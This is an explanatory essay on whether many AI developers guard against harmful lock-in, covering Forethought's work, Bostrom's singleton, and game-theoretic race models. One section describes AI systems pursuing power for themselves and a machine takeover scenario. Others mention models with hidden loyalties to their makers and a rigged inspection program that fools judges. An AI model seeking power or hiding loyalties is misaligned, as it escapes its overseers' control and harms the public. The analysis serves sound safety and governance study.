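# Does a diverse field of AI developers protect against harmful lock-in?

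## What lock-in is and what counts as a diverse field

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world, such as a moral view, a belief, a technology or a ruler, is very likely to persist for a very long time and is hard to reverse. Interest in lock-in has grown with artificial intelligence because advanced AI might let a government or a company keep such a feature in place far longer than any past regime did. Who develops advanced AI, and how many developers there are, therefore matters.

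People disagree about whether having many independent AI developers protects against harmful lock-in. Some see it as a safeguard because no developer can impose its values on everyone else, and an error at one company stays there. Others expect the developers to race and cut corners on safety to stay ahead, which would make a bad permanent outcome more likely. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, weighs both views in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) Forethought's best guess is that merging the Western projects into one would do net harm because it would concentrate power, but the group calls this guess very uncertain. Many companies may also produce nearly identical models, in which case the world would face the dangers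 of a race with little of the safeguard.

### When a feature is locked in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at some time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with only a reduced set of outcomes still at all probable. The uncertainty is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations and knows far more than anyone alive, but who still treats the weather as chance, so lock-in can happen without anybody noticing. The paper's examples include human extinction and the dispersal of many independent groups into space in different directions, which would make disunity permanent because nobody could coordinate the groups again.

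The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid this wording because whether change is possible depends on whose options count. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a case that fits Ord's definition poorly: a society whose rulers could change their minds, and with them the society, but never will. MacAskill wants the term to cover that society, and knows of no better definition than the one in *AGI and Lock-in*.

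The definition still has faults. It leaves unclear how much uncertainty is "notable", so the line between lock-in and ordinary path-dependence, where outcomes depend on what happened earlier, is blurred. It also doesn't distinguish a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains willing to reconsider.

### Values, beliefs and capabilities

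Value lock-in concerns the goals or moral views that steer a society or its AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call it global when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was once possible and will very probably never adopt values from outside it. They reserve the term for cases that last millions of years or more. MacAskill gives the example of a dominant power that builds an AGI to enforce a constitution and keeps copies of the original system so it can check every successor against them.

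*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is about belief lock-in, in which some ideas become dominant and persistent while the alternatives become marginal or vanish. Its example of a false belief is geocentrism, the doctrine that the sun and planets circle the earth. Astronomers abandoned it after well over a thousand years, so by the standard of millions of years it was entrenched rather than locked in. The worry about AI is a feedback loop in which a chatbot learns beliefs from what people write and repeats them to its users, whose writing then trains the next version.

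Capability lock-in occurs when one technical approach, or one developer's lead, persists until alternatives can no longer catch up. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to claim the unowned resources of the solar system. Those resources might provide a billion times the energy the earth receives from the sun, and their owner could outgrow every rival without going to war. An actor that far ahead could presumably lock in values as well.

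Lock-in does harm when what persists is bad and nobody still has both the means and the will to correct it. Qiu and colleagues mention slavery as a harmful belief on which a population might converge. If it had become permanent in this way, no later abolitionist could have undone it. But lock-in is not bad by definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would like some things, such as basic human rights, to last for a very long time, and they point out that keeping bad values out for good may require making some things permanent. They find it plausibly good to have an institution that only a few approved processes can change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This complicates the case for diversity, because the divisions that stop anyone from imposing a tyranny may also prevent agreement on a lasting ban on weapons that could end civilisation.

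### One power or several

In a unipolar world, a single actor holds decisive power; in a multipolar world, several do. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* treats the two terms as the ends of a range, with a handful of national AI projects somewhere in between.

The unipolar extreme is called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue an enormous variety of ends. Bostrom also allows that a singleton could form without conquest if all advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, since they would together count as one agency. By the same reasoning, a dozen AI companies could amount to a singleton if their systems all pursued the same goals.

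Lock-in can also happen when there are several powers. MacAskill notes that each country could use AGI to entrench its own values at home, that two countries could bind themselves by a treaty that AGI enforces, and that a balance of power could last indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack.

### Companies, lineages, behaviour and people

"A diverse field" can mean many companies, many model lineages, models that behave differently, or many people with a say. Writers often count companies and hope the other kinds of diversity follow. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan argues that competition among developers would keep the American industry from becoming a "digital monoculture". A monoculture is a field whose models behave alike, whoever makes them. *Epistemic diversity across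 language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) reports that computer scientists already use the word for current AI, because large models trained on vast portions of the internet produce broadly similar output. Corrigan's argument therefore also depends on separate companies building models that differ, which they may not do.

One reason is that models from different companies can belong to the same lineage. A model lineage is a family of models that share a base model or training data, or in which one model's outputs were used to train the next, which engineers call distillation. Suppose five companies each train their next model largely on the outputs of the other four. After a few rounds there are still five companies, each with its own owner and prices, but their models are close to a single lineage, and a flaw in any one model can spread to the others.

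The extent to which companies have distilled competitors' models is disputed. Toner (2026), a researcher on US–China competition and a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba-associated campaigns alone. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless.

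Even if Anthropic's numbers are accurate, they count queries. Counting lineages would require knowing how much of each Chinese model descends from an American one. At least one large company also seems to have avoided distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. If that is right, maintaining a separate lineage slows a company down, and competition gives companies a reason not to do it.

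Behaviour can also vary within one lineage and under one owner. Forethought imagines a single AGI project that lets many companies fine-tune its models (train them further for their own purposes) and compete to sell access. Catholics, Confucians and secular liberals could then have assistants that answer moral questions quite differently, which would make the field diverse in behaviour. But the owner could end the arrangement. Forethought notes that the project would be open as a matter of policy, not because it had to be to survive competition, so the openness would be easier to reverse. Tailoring may also protect less against belief lock-in than one would expect. Qiu and colleagues argue that fitting a model to each user merely breaks one large echo chamber into many small ones.

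A field's diversity also depends on who makes the decisions. A powerholder is a person or group with real influence over how the long-term future goes. Five companies, each controlled by its founder, have five powerholders. One public project that answers to an elected parliament could spread influence among millions of voters, even though it counts as only one developer.

Which count matters depends on the danger. Independent powerholders with their own resources are a check on a seizure of power, even if they all run the same model, provided the model has no hidden loyalty to its maker. But they do little to stop a false belief that the shared model spreads. Protecting against that requires models that give different answers, and who sells them matters less. Anyone who argues that having many companies makes the world safe from lock-in has to say which of these protections they are relying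 on.

### The effective number

Whatever one counts, a bare total misleads when the members differ in size. A market with one giant and four tiny rivals has five companies but not the diversity of five equals. Ecologists have the same trouble with species, and their answer is the effective number: how many equally common types would give the diversity actually observed. The formula, as set out by van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, is

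D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of type i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain one would be about the type of a member drawn at random. The exponential turns that uncertainty back into a count.

If five companies each have 20 per cent of the market, each contributes −0.2 × ln 0.2, or 0.322, to the entropy. The total is 1.609, and its exponential is 5. If the shares are instead 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the contributions are 0.306, 0.322, 0.230, 0.150 and 0.150. The total is then 1.158, and its exponential is about 3.2, so the market is roughly as diverse as one with three companies of equal size.

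The effective number reflects two of the ingredients of diversity that van Dam distinguishes, variety (how many types there are) and balance (how evenly the members are spread across them), but not disparity (how much the types differ). Five identical models with equal shares would therefore score 5, the maximum for five types. One crude fix is to merge related types. If the companies with 60, 20 and 10 per cent all sell models of one lineage, the shares by lineage are 90, 5 and 5, and the effective number drops to about 1.5.

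Van Dam proposes a finer correction that counts features, such as the occupations an industry employs. Three industries of equal size, each employing three occupations, count as three if no occupations overlap. They count as about 2.1 if all three share one occupation, and as about 1.9 if each pair shares a different one, even though any two industries are equally similar in both cases. Comparing AI models two at a time could likewise miss how features are shared across the whole group.

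Hodel and West apply the plain formula to language models. In their experiment, sixteen equally weighted models score 16, even though all of them began as copies of one pretrained model and differ only in the text each has learned from since. The score also depends on whether shares are measured by users, revenue or computing power.

### Two hills in the fog

Some of the evidence on diversity comes from computer programs that look for good solutions by trial and improvement. The search is like walking through hills in thick fog, where height represents how good a solution is, which researchers call its fitness. A walker who only steps uphill will climb a low hill nearby and stop at the top, even if there is a much higher hill across the valley. The top of the low hill is a local optimum, a solution that no small change can improve even though a better one exists further away.

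A program can also search with a hundred walkers. They are its search population, the set of candidate solutions it holds at one time. In each round, every walker takes a small random step, and then the program replaces walkers on low ground with copies of those on high ground, which is called selection. If a few walkers reach the low hill early, while the only one heading for the high hill is still in the valley, selection removes that one. Soon all hundred stand on top of the low hill, where they search little better than a single walker would.

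This collapse into near-copies is called premature convergence. Programmers guard against it with diversity-preserving mechanisms, which are rules that stop one kind of solution from displacing all the others. They may also split the walkers into groups that search separately, and only occasionally copy solutions between the groups, a step called migration.

MacAskill describes lock-in using the same landscape turned upside down, where a ball rolls over the hills for a while and eventually settles in a valley. The analogy with industry is imperfect because the researcher decides what fitness measures in a program, while companies depend on revenue and investment to survive. A field that becomes steadily more profitable may be moving away from what is good for everyone else.

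### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question, because it would require watching many worlds, some with one developer and some with twenty, for a million years. Strategic arguments address the question directly, but they rest on guesses about how governments and companies would behave. Mathematical models of races make such guesses explicit, though the guesses may still be wrong. Researchers can prove results about search programs, or repeat experiments with them thousands of times, but only on search landscapes they designed themselves. Experiments with groups of people, or with language models that learn from one another, are closer to the real case, but the tasks are small and the time is short. Measurements of deployed models show how alike they are now, not whether more difference would protect against lock-in. Markets and companies have a long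 record of entrenchment and of escape from it, but all of it comes from a time when no technology could have enforced its owner's wishes after the owner's death.

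## Arguments about how many should hold power

Every government so far has depended on people, who age, die, change their minds and sometimes rebel. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would end this dependence and allow an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. The paper claims that this will be feasible, not that it is likely. It adds that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to set up and arm the institution. Whether several independent powers would prevent lock-in depends largely on how necessary that agreement is.

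### How an institution could last a million years

To last, an institution first needs a record of its purpose. Writing preserves only a little of what a writer thinks, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a modern dilemma. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind, such as a system that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the founders, and consult it about new cases. Digital copies also barely decay. If each copy of a digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage, the majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and the majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping copies on several continents protects them from fires and earthquakes.

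The institution also needs agents who will do as it intends. Human officials want status and safety for themselves, whereas AGI systems could in principle pursue only the institution's goals. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend is called the alignment problem, and it is unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. Systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban competing AI, so it could accept systems that are slow and expensive to check. An institution with strong rivals couldn't accept those drawbacks.

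Even a well-aligned system's goals might drift as it learns. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, or check them against a stored copy of the original. It could also put a decision to many copies with different experiences and follow the majority. If some argument reliably changed the systems' goals, the institution could keep the systems from encountering it or, in the extreme case, stop philosophical inquiry altogether.

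Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. If it already dominates the world, it can build loyal AGI systems that far outnumber everyone else and can watch anyone who might be dangerous. It would probably need to stop others from doing only a few things, mainly building weapons of mass destruction, building up comparable power, and leaving for unclaimed parts of space. The main enemy it might not survive is an alien civilisation, which might be stronger at first contact.

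Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about memory and defence solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they cannot rule out every way goals might change. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, since a society could simply stagnate. They see at least a 20 per cent chance that stability is feasible for trillions of years.

### What rivals have done to past regimes

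Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without fighting it. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other societies were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

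Regimes also change for reasons that have less to do with rivals, such as when leaders die and their successors disagree with them, or when the army turns against the government. A regime with ageless rulers and a loyal machine army would avoid both problems, no matter how many other countries there were. Researchers disagree about how much difference ending ageing would make. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

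A future invention might favour one set of values over another, as farming favoured hierarchy and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that such an advantage changes who rules only if the competing groups are fairly equal to begin with. A coalition that already dominates could stay in power despite it.

Bostrom says that when a badly run state has neighbours, they may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and its reformers can point to a better society next door. None of this can happen in a bad singleton. This is the best reason to want several powers, but it applies only if the powers differ. If five countries had all made the same mistake, their reformers would have no better society to point to.

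### Lock-in among several powers

Rivals offer little protection against lock-in if they cannot force one another to change. In an August 2025 essay that restates and extends the argument of *AGI and Lock-in*, MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer. Whoever claimed them first, or bought them at auction, could then keep them indefinitely. The sun probably emits enough energy in a few minutes or hours to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light, so the claiming could also start early. There would still be many powers, but they could change one another only through trade, persuasion and example.

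Rivals might also agree to a lock-in together. At present, no state can guarantee that it will keep a deal, so each fears that the other will break it after becoming stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speculate that countries with different values could jointly design AI systems around a compromise and arm those systems to enforce it. MacAskill adds that this would work only if each side could verify that every military and police AI in both countries obeyed the treaty, which would require reading an AI's goals from its internal workings.

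Enemies may find it hard to build a treaty enforcer they can both trust. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about an imaginary disarmament treaty. Entrants had to write software for an inspection device that would cheat without expert judges noticing. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a real warhead, so a country could have taken credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. If one side can secretly rig a jointly built enforcer, permanent treaties will be rare, including desirable ones.

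A group could gain permanent power without planning for it at the outset. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it is probably possible already. He also expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the others, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a decisive one. If so, today's diversity of developers might not last, and it would matter mainly by affecting who has a say inside the winning coalition.

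### One Western project or several

Forethought's note on merging the Western AGI projects deals with the period before anyone has won the race to AGI. A merger would remove the pressure on Western companies to race one another, although teams inside the single project might still race. Regulation could also slow the companies without a merger.

Competition can also lead companies to make AI safer. They may look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them. Customer demand improves safety only when customers can tell which product is safer. They are unlikely to notice that a chatbot is secretly loyal to its maker, though they can notice when it insults them.

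The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause at the dangerous stage between human-level and superhuman AI. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and therefore slower. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop.

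Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Such a project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose a hidden loyalty in its models. It would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would fall further behind. And it would probably work more closely with the American government, because the president's time would not be divided among several projects. Its founders could design in checks and balances, but Forethought has seen no plan that would clearly stop the project from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

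Merging AI projects into one could both help and harm information security. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. It would also be a more valuable target and might attract serious attacks earlier. Forethought thinks a merger would make model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) harder to steal. But it would also give China more reason to try, so security would improve mostly against less capable thieves.

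Forethought's main conclusion is that nobody should be confident a merger would be good. It tentatively opposes one, partly because of the danger of concentrated power and partly because it believes governments can feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Someone who doubted that governments would do so could accept the rest of the reasoning and still prefer a merger. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* raises a consideration against centralization: if one project seemed about to take over the world, nuclear-armed rivals might attack first.

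### When the AI systems themselves hold power

The arguments so far concern people and institutions that control AI. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AI systems that pursue power for themselves. They ask whether one superintelligence or several would shape the future, a question they call the polarity problem.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one, provided they didn't fight constantly. If each has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values and only one survives, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence through alliances, as small countries do. But a long war among the machines could wipe out humanity even if none of them targeted it.

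The argument relies on the systems turning out differently. If ten systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being friendly, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will be. If all ten are near-copies from one model lineage, that chance stays close to 10 per cent, and humanity also faces the risk of war.

Whether several would survive depends, in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, on timing. Let A be the time the leading system needs to prepare a crippling attack, D the time the runner-up needs to prepare a defence, and L how far the runner-up lags behind. The leader wins outright if

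A < L + D

If the lag averages 60, the attack 6 and the defence 3, with modest uncertainty around each, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is 15 and an attack takes 30, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. More AGI projects mean shorter lags, so a crowded field is more likely to stay multipolar. But if defence takes longer than attack, the leader wins even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that this is fairly likely, partly because in cybersecurity an attacker needs only one hole that the defender has missed. Heavy spending on defence could reverse the attacker's advantage by closing most of the holes.

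### How many powerholders would be best

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity*, published in April 2026, uses models to estimate how many powerholders would give the best chance of a nearly ideal future. The estimate is roughly between 10,000 and a million, assuming that any two powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen people alive today.

One model has three types of powerholder. Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and don't much care what happens beyond it. When space resources are auctioned, the easygoers bid up prices nearby, and the other two types divide the distant galaxies between them. In the model, the value of the future is the bodhisattvas' share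 of those galaxies, B/(B + R), where B and R are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

Let p be the chance that a random powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance of a rival. With N powerholders, the chance that there is nobody of either type is (1 − p − q)^N, and the future is then worth roughly nothing. Otherwise the bodhisattvas get p/(p + q) on average, so

expected share = p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^N)

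If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 a rival, the results are as follows.

| Powerholders | Expected share of the possible value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 |

The heads of five AI companies would be near the top of this table, with far fewer people than are needed for the benefit to appear. Going from one ruler to five multiplies the expected share by five, but only to 0.05 per cent. On these numbers, adding a sixth company would achieve almost nothing, while giving thousands of shareholders or millions of voters real influence could achieve a great deal.

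That conclusion holds only if bodhisattvas are rare, and Forethought's estimate of how common they are ranges from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought reached this range by multiplying guesses about how many people are committed enough to doing good, how many of those would reflect in the right way, and how many would start from the right intuitions. If a quarter of people were bodhisattvas and another quarter rivals, five powerholders would already give an expected share of 0.48.

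Another benefit of numbers appears if nearly everyone wants vast resources for a private project but also cares slightly about some shared good. Person i's satisfaction is

uᵢ = xᵢ + m × y

where xᵢ is spending on that person's own project, y is everyone's spending on the shared good, and m is how much a unit of the shared good is worth compared with a unit of the private one. If N people each move one unit to the shared good, each loses 1 and gains m × N, so the deal pays only when N is at least 1/m. A good that people value at a thousandth of their own projects needs a thousand contributors. Forethought guesses that m lies between one-millionth and 1, with every factor of ten equally likely. On that guess, five powerholders could profitably fund the shared good about 12 per cent of the time, 10,000 could do so 67 per cent of the time, and a million always could. They would also need a government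 or a binding contract, because each of them gains by letting the others pay.

Moral reflection goes better with a handful of powerholders than with one. A lone dictator may hear only flatterers, whereas ten or a hundred powerholders with different ideologies have equals who can contradict them. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one powerholder to tens or hundreds, as long as they talk to one another and don't retreat into circles of friends and fawning AIs. A larger group is more likely to include people with rare moral views, who might develop an insight that everyone else had missed. But the group could get the same benefit from a single member who told a superintelligence to make the best case for every known moral view. Forethought guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 powerholders would do this, so it sees no further gain beyond about 10,000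 powerholders.

Having more powerholders also makes it more likely that one of them is a destroyer, someone willing and able to ruin everything, perhaps by triggering a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. In Forethought's extended model, one destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero. If one person in a million is a destroyer and the other rates are as in the table, the expected share is still about 0.43 with 10,000 powerholders. It drops to 0.18 with a million, because at least one of them is probably a destroyer. Averaging over destroyer rates from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, Forethought finds that adding powerholders helps up to about 10,000 and does harm after that. It gives this model less weight than the others because it doubts that one actor could do so much damage before the rest intervened.

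All these rates are guesses. Forethought suspects that the true optimum is higher than its models indicate, since they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. Its most serious caveat is that small groups who take power together, such as employees of one AI company, usually know each other and come from similar backgrounds, so they differ much less than random strangers would. Five founders with the same education, investors and outlook might have an effective number closer to two, in which case the table's figure for five people would be too favourable to them.

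### When competition chooses the values

These models hold values fixed and vary who gets to act on them. But competition may also determine which values survive. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who have moved their minds onto computers and outsource their thinking. They rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and eventually one that makes their decisions. Anyone who keeps a whole mind loses out to more efficient competitors. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious, but competition eliminates friendship, art and play because they don't raise output.

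Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but he argues that past progress doesn't guarantee we will avoid them. A country could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole minds, but it would fall behind countries that did neither. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this kind of evolution, because it has no outside competitors to overtake it if it pursues something other than output.

The spread of farming may be an early example of competition making people worse off. Farming fed more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced, and Assadi argues that most people would not have chosen the change. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces but almost nobody would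 have chosen. Such a future could become locked in if people eventually ran out of major inventions, because the practices that were most competitive at that point might then remain forever. A world of many powers could therefore reach a permanent outcome without any tyrant imposing it.

Assadi sees three ways to avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so great that a group can ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could before ships reached them. If each has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding when the ones before it have failed, there is a one in eight chance that all three fail. An evolutionary future is at least that likely if competition always prevails without them. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers, but shows that dismissing the danger requires great confidence in at least one of the three.

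One reply is that competitors need not give up their values to compete. A group that loves art could work as hard as its rivals now and devote its resources to art once it was secure. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) describes a world in which AI systems gain power equally well whatever their final goals, so that one set of values has little advantage over another. But a group that wants its successors to love art has to keep checking that they do, while a rival that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the checks and may grow faster. The elaborate tests and resets described in the paper are easiest for an institution that has already won the competition.

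Another reply is that competition leaves people a lot of freedom today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions have probably slowed their growth, yet no competitor has wiped them out. Assadi accepts that competition is weak at present but thinks this may be temporary. Incomes are far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for selection to favour one set of institutions for long, but both conditions could change.

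Cooperation sometimes works without a world government. Assadi describes how, in the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey drew lots for numbered fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. They could easily see who was in the wrong place, whereas rival AI powers may not be able to see inside one another's data centres. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself, to preserve some of the protection that independent states give one another. But that variety, like the openness of a single AGI project, would last only as long as those in charge wanted it.

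## Mathematical models of AI races

Whether several developers are safer than one depends partly on how much safety they would give up to beat one another. Economists and political scientists have tried to work this out with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In a race, the equilibrium may leave every player worse off than a different set of choices would.

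### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

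A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping all its precautions, while at µ = 5 it could close only a fifth of the gap.

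Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let D be the gap between the most capable team and the runner-up, and let s be the leader's safety. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − D, and its payoff is then about s − D. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). So it leaves the leader alone as long as

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ D/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying ahead, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, where D is the gap and e is the enmity, or full safety if D is larger than e. With a gap of 0.3, it chooses 30 per cent safety if enmity is 1 and 60 per cent if enmity is 0.5.

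The average gap is easy to find when µ = 1. The capabilities of n teams are n random points on a line from 0 to 1, and they cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length. The gap between the two highest points is one of those pieces, so it averages 1/(n + 1). If e = 1, that is also the winner's average safety, and

risk of disaster = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

The risk is 67 per cent with two teams, 75 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five, which matches the paper's general formula, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). A lone team would have no reason to skimp on safety, so the first rival adds most of the risk. A sixth team raises it only from 83 to 86 per cent.

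### What the teams know

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams with less information. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier by ε. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), so less capable teams take more risk.

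With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every case, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team in that position has to consider that cutting safety would win it only a few close races, while making its victory more dangerous in all the races it would have won anyway. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind could lose by being that cautious. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were effectively ignorant of their positions, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish test results for the models they release, so they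 know rather more about one another.

Adding a team sometimes leaves the risk unchanged. With µ = 5, e = 1 and no information, the risk is zero for up to five teams, and a sixth raises it to 17 per cent. More teams can reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

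The model treats developers' capabilities as independent. Developers who share a model lineage would probably be closer in capability, which would narrow the leader's gap and leave less room for safety. Developers with opposed moral views have more to lose if a rival wins, so their enmity is higher. Diversity of values, which is supposed to stop one set of values from taking over, therefore also gives developers a stronger reason to race.

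Sharing the prize would weaken that reason. Under a windfall clause, companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the Armstrong model and shows that, before a clear leader emerges, the promise can in theory bring full safety and leave every company better off. The clause's original purpose was fairness, including avoiding the lock-in of harmful values.

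### Companies that copy what works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 companies that copy whichever strategy has been earning well, instead of assuming that teams calculate their best move. Some companies always take precautions, some never do, and some start by taking precautions and then repeat their rival's last move. A company that skips precautions moves v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that destroys everything it has earned.

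Consider a short race, in which the final prize dwarfs anything the companies earn on the way. Two safe companies share the prize at the end. Two unsafe ones get there v times as fast, so they earn v times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe when 1 > v(1 − p), which means

p > 1 − 1/v

Safety spreads only if it also does well against unsafe rivals. Count the prize as worth 1 per round to a safe company that wins it alone. A safe company gets 1/2 against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets v(1 − p) against a safe one and half of that against another unsafe one. If companies meet both kinds equally often, safety pays better when 1/2 > 1.5 × v(1 − p), or

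p > 1 − 1/(3v)

If skipping precautions makes a company one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and his co-authors call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this range, all the companies would be better off if they were all safe, but imitation leads them all to skip precautions, so regulation helps. Above 0.78, companies take precautions without regulation, and below 0.33, regulation lowers their earnings.

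Han and colleagues find that having more than two companies in each race mainly changes the upper threshold. Repeating the calculation for five companies, with every possible number of unsafe rivals treated as equally likely, raises this threshold from 0.78 to 0.94 and makes the dilemma zone much wider. When the final prize is far off, steady earnings matter more than speed, and safe strategies do better.

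The finding that regulation can do harm calls for caution, because the model defines "welfare" as the companies' average payoff. The results hold when one company's setback also hurts the others, but the model leaves out everyone outside the race. A 30 per cent chance of failure might be tolerable for a new product, but if the failure were an irreversible catastrophe, this finding would not justify calling regulation harmful.

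### When a safety improvement or a lead backfires

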